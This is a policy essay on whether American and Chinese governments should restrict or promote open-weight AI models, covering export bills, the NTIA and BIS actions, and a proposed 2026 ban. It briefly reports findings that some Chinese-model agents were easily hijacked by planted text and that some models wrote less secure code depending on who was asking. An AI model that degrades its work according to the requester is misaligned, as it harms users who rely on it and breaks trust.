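Michael McCaul and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act*, or ENFORCE Act, in the House of Representatives on 8 May 2024. As introduced, the bill let the president require any American to get a licence before exporting a "covered" AI system, and its definition of an AI system expressly included weights. A system was covered if it performed well, or could foreseeably be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, such as helping people build chemical or biological weapons, breaking into computers, or escaping human control. This applied even if the developer had added safeguards.

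That text does not mention or exempt open models. Anyone can download weights from a public website, so requiring a licence for exports could in practice have banned publishing them. Export rules normally do not cover published information, but the bill extended the licensing power to items outside existing controls.

McCaul described the bill differently when his committee debated it two weeks later. In remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said the Commerce Department lacked clear authority over exports of AI systems, and the bill would let it control closed systems without "affecting open-source models". The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no later action, so the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

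In November 2024, after the report on ChatBIT, McCaul presented the same bill as the way to keep American AI from China. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because ChatBIT's developers had downloaded an open model, and a law that left open models alone would not have stopped them.

McCaul also did not estimate what China gained from American models. He compared AI with the Manhattan Project and cited a congressional commission's finding that China was using commercial advances in AI to prepare for a war over Taiwan. That finding is evidence of what the Chinese army wants, not of how much an American release helps it.

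### What the Commerce Department concluded in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

NTIA thought that "countries of concern", including China, could gain from open American models in several ways. A company that downloads one can spend its training budget on products and marketing instead, and a government can redirect its subsidies. Engineers can learn from the model's design. Armies can run it on their own computers, where American developers can't see what they ask. Open weights could also weaken the controls on chips, because a country that can download a good model needs less hardware.

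The evidence for these gains was limited. As an example of learning from a model's design, NTIA noted that leading laboratories had used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models with similar abilities. 01.AI's Yi fits that description, but the company still paid for a full training run, so the example does little to support the worry about chip controls. An army that wants to use a model of Llama's quality can get around those controls by downloading the weights, but a laboratory that wants to build a better model still needs the chips.

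NTIA also recorded that OpenAI had told the agency it had disrupted hackers with links to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT. Adversaries were therefore using a closed model when they could have downloaded open ones, although OpenAI could at least shut their accounts.

NTIA said it was "unknown" how much marginal risk open models add to rivals' military research, and how much American open models support rivals' AI development. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

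It listed as a benefit that good, free American models may discourage foreign governments from building their own and will lead developers worldwide to build software around American technology. China built its own models anyway. In other countries, the argument depended on American models remaining the best free ones, and when they didn't, AI Singapore switched from Llama to Qwen, a Chinese model.

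NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them, but kept open the option of limiting certain future classes of weights. It wanted the government to measure, among other things, the lag between closed and open models, which can serve as a warning period. If open models take five months to match closed ones, officials who see a dangerous ability in a closed model have about five months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. NTIA conceded that the warning might fail, because evidence of a danger may appear only after a model that poses it has been released.

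The department has since measured such lags through CAISI, this time for Chinese models. American officials could in principle use a warning to stop an American release, but five months' notice of a Chinese one gives them time only to repair software and prepare defences.

### The export rule that exempted published weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American export controls on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the controls by citing intelligence assessments that advanced models could help foreign armies and spies, support cyberattacks and make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop.

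According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the controls applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability and would normally have refused licences to send such weights to China, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreigners trained abroad on controlled chips.

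The export controls exempted published weights and two kinds of closed model. The first was any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. The second, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), was a closed model built on published weights with further training of at most 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever is more.

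To see how the exemptions fit together, suppose that the largest open model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Model | Training operations | Licence needed to export the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Small closed model | 0.8 × 10^26 | No, below the threshold |
| Medium closed model | 1.5 × 10^26 | No, weaker than the largest open model |
| Closed model built on the open one | 2.15 × 10^26 | No, the extra training is under 10 percent |
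| Large closed model | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same large model, once published | 3 × 10^26 | No |

No open model was that large in January 2025. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the two exemptions for closed models would have covered no models at first, but they would have mattered as open models grew.

BIS's reasoning for the second row resembles Commey's formula. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule, quotes BIS as arguing that nobody who threatens American security would bother to obtain a closed model weaker than one they can download. That is sensible, but it can't justify the last row, which let a developer release its best model to every Chinese company without the licence it needed to send the model to just one. BIS based this exemption on a separate judgment, also quoted in the essay, that the benefits of open weights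 "currently" outweighed their risks. At the time, the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones and no leading American laboratory was about to publish its flagship, so the gap in the rule had little practical effect.

Compute was also a poor way to compare open and closed models. DeepSeek-V3 outscored the largest Llama 3.1 model with about an eleventh of the compute, but by BIS's measure it was much weaker. American closed models might therefore have stayed under export controls even after an efficient Chinese laboratory had released an open model that was just as good.

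The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced the rule's withdrawal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and told officials not to enforce it. The Trump administration objected that the rule burdened companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. Neither objection concerned open weights or what rivals gain from them. BIS promised a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS had not said when the new rule would come or what it would contain.

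### The 2025 Action Plan

Two months later, the administration went from tolerating open weights to promoting them. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the familiar benefits for start-ups, scientists and organisations with sensitive data. It adds that open models could become global standards in business and research, and so have "geostrategic value". The plan leaves developers to decide whether to release a model, but proposes making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power.

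Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some administration officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The plan's passage on open models doesn't weigh that benefit against the value of setting standards. The comparison may have seemed irrelevant by then, because America no longer had the "leading open models" the plan called for. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* observed that American start-ups were mostly building on Qwen, though larger companies were warier of Chinese models.

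Both NTIA and the White House thought wide use of American models would give the United States influence. NTIA could not determine whether that influence would outweigh what rivals might gain, but the White House's Action Plan assumed it would. Adoption data since then only partly support that assumption, because users leave a model family soon after a better one appears.

### Chinese weights in American hands

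By July 2026, officials in Washington who had once feared that Chinese engineers would download American models were worried about Americans downloading Chinese ones. Fortune reported that the unveiling of Kimi K3 led policymakers to raise the possibility of a crackdown. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property through distillation. Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying".

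Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, described a ban that Trump was reportedly discussing with a small group of advisers. The ban was meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead.

A ban on American use would do little to stop attackers abroad, who already have the weights. It might help Americans who would otherwise run an unsafe model. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites CAISI's finding that agents built on the Chinese models it tested were much easier to hijack with text planted by an attacker than agents built on American models. Some of the Chinese models also wrote less secure code depending on who was asking. These findings are a reason to keep certain models out of hospitals or government offices, but they matter much less for a student using one to summarise articles.

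A US ban on Chinese weights would not protect the American lead by slowing Moonshot's research. It could cost Moonshot licence fees from American cloud hosts, but Cursor and other companies that build on Chinese weights would have to pay more for a substitute or train their own models.

Most of the industry opposed a ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the July 2026 letter defending open weights. Michele Catasta of Replit, which sells programming tools, said a ban would set an "awful precedent" and that Chinese competition helped hold down prices. Dario Amodei called banning open models protectionist and ineffective.

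Forlini doubted that the companies were acting mainly on principle. Replit, for instance, had a commercial interest because it builds its products on other companies' models. OpenAI's interest was less obvious. It had needed to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and a ban on Chinese models would have strengthened the precedent that officials decide which models companies may offer. These interests are real, but a ban still faces the practical objection that the weights are already widely available.

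The threat had not become a general ban by late October, when the Manhattan Institute described American cloud companies as still offering Chinese models to their customers. The government did set up a framework under which developers show it their most advanced models before release, which Forlini described as technically voluntary. In August, *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (Park, 2026) reported that the framework did not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, but this is unconfirmed, and the site that published it appears to publish machine-written articles. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details.

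If Park is right, the framework burdens American closed models but not their Chinese competitors. Even a framework that formally covered open models would be hard to apply to Moonshot, which has no reason to seek the US government's permission.

### Did American restrictions send users to China?

Critics of the administration argue that its measures made Chinese models more attractive. According to Forlini, the administration cited security in June 2026 when it effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The Economist linked Fable's absence to companies' trials of open models.

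The timing fits, since Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter jumped that month. But Z.ai also released the much cheaper GLM-5.2 that month, and Chinese models had been gaining on the site for over a year. American use also grew despite the withdrawal. The monthly totals don't show whether customers switched because their supplier was unreliable or because they found a cheaper one.

The claim is more convincing about firms' plans than about their purchases in June. A company that has lost its main model overnight has reason to keep a copy of another that nobody can withdraw. That could be an American model, but in June the best downloadable models were Chinese. A measure meant to keep American capabilities from foreigners therefore gave American companies a reason to learn to use Chinese models.

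### Beijing's position

Chinese officials also face the question of whether open releases help rivals, since China now publishes the strongest open models and American companies build on them. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day China learned of Kimi K3, Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue.

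Webster disagrees. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. Xi used it in the first of four principles, and the second called for awareness of risks and for secure and controllable AI. He closed by urging better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy has long demanded both development and security, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI gives them equal weight. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

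The Chinese government could stop the releases. Webster therefore infers that officials did not regard the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They had several reasons to allow it. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut American firms, whose government restricts China's access to chips.

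Webster doubts the popular theory that Beijing will close the models once dissidents can use them against the Communist Party. The most capable models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people would have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese targets a more plausible trigger.

Mark Witzke, a technology policy scholar at the University of California San Diego, made a similar prediction in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026). He said that as open models approach the hacking and biological abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

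Beijing has so far been able to put off the choice because Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggest. But if Chinese models match Mythos Preview in early 2027, as the trend in Epoch AI's index implies, and their hacking ability keeps pace, officials will soon have to decide whether to let anyone download a Chinese equivalent of a model that Anthropic first gave only to selected organisations. DeepSeek's short-lived policy of December 2026, which set stricter conditions for models at the closed frontier, suggests that at least one laboratory was preparing for that decision.

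A restriction on releases would also affect China's own progress, because its laboratories learn from one another's releases. If Beijing kept the weights from foreigners but let Chinese laboratories share them, it would preserve some of this exchange but lose foreign users. It would also have to trust every recipient not to leak a file that fits on one hard drive.

### Restricting exports of weights

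An export restriction slows a rival only if the rival can't get or build an equivalent soon enough to avoid a meaningful delay. For open weights, this came closest to being true in 2023, before Chinese developers released models stronger than LLaMA. A ban early that year might have delayed some of them by months.

By late 2026, almost no model that an American company is likely to publish meets the condition. Even Muse Spark Open came out after Kimi K3's weights were public. If an American company withheld such a model, Chinese laboratories would still have their own, but American firms would lose one they could lawfully alter and host.

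Restricting unpublished weights protects something a rival lacks, because the best closed models are still some months ahead of anything it can download. The restriction also places little burden on OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't want to hand over their weights anyway. But it delays the rival by at most about the length of that lead, and only if the rival can't steal the weights. It also doesn't prevent distillation through an API.

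### Public money for open models

The signatories of the July letter, which Microsoft (2026) hosts on its website, asked the government to pay for computing power and shared datasets. The Action Plan had already proposed wider access to computing power. These measures would help only if a lack of money is keeping American developers from releasing good open models.

Lack of money clearly limits universities and small non-profits in training open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have the most capable models, can afford to train open ones but choose to sell closed ones. Nvidia already pays for its own open models. Public money would therefore help most with work that no company can charge for, such as publishing complete training data and recipes.

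If the purpose is to get ahead of China, American users must also gain more from these publications than Chinese laboratories do, and this second condition is harder to meet. Published recipes are most useful to people with the chips and engineers to apply them, and Chinese laboratories are better equipped to do so than almost anyone outside the leading American companies. A government that wants a larger technical lead might therefore be paying to help both sides, though this need not worry one that mainly wants better science or cheaper software.

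### A safe harbour in return for releases

American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose granting this protection only to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the models' risks. They argue that developers choose Chinese models chiefly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

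The proposal depends on that diagnosis, but the adoption data suggest that model quality matters more than a predictable release schedule. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, gained many users even though OpenAI had not promised a successor. A schedule would help companies choose a model to build on, but few would choose a clearly worse model because its releases were predictable.

The models would therefore have to be fairly new. The best open models are three to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a closed model older than that is probably no better than what people can already download. Releasing newer models is expensive because more of their revenue is still to come. If a model's revenue halves every twelve weeks, as it appears to in OpenRouter's data, a three-month-old model has yet to earn about 47 percent of its lifetime revenue, a seven-month-old one 17 percent, and a year-old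 one 5 percent. Laboratories would gladly give up 5 percent for protection from antitrust suits, but whether they would risk 47 percent depends on how much they think they lose to distillation, and nobody has measured those losses well.

The trade could also defeat its own purpose, because the better the laboratories blocked distillation from their closed models, the more their open ones would help Chinese competitors. It works only if the released models are too old to teach Chinese laboratories much but still good enough to win users from them. With a lead of three to seven months, few models would meet both conditions.

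### Conditions based on what rivals already have

A government could allow the release of any model that adds little to what is already public, instead of banning or encouraging all releases. NTIA's marginal test, the exemption for weaker closed models in the 2025 rule and DeepSeek's three levels are all based on this idea.

To apply it, officials must be able to tell when two models are equivalent for the purpose that worries them. Their record on this is poor. BIS's measure would have ranked DeepSeek-V3 far below a weaker model. A general index would have handled that case better but Kimi K3 worse, because K3 ranked near the top despite being weak at exploiting software. A regulator who treated K3 as proof that dangerous hacking ability was already public could have approved the release of a much more dangerous model. Separate tests for each danger avoid this mistake, but someone has to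 keep running them as models change.

The rival must also be able to use the substitute. A Chinese laboratory with its own data centre can run Kimi K3, but a small criminal group might not be able to. Releasing an equally capable model that runs on one processor would give that group something new. Conditions written with China in mind could therefore be too loose for other actors.

Chinese releases would also loosen the American rule. Each strong model that Moonshot or DeepSeek published would raise the level below which American companies could publish freely. If Beijing stopped the releases, that level would stay where it was while closed models kept improving. American limits on open weights would therefore depend partly on decisions made in China. This dependence would not matter for slowing a rival, since there is little point in withholding from China abilities that its own companies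 have just released. But it would tie American efforts to keep dangerous abilities from everyone else to the judgment of a government whose intentions Washington distrusts.
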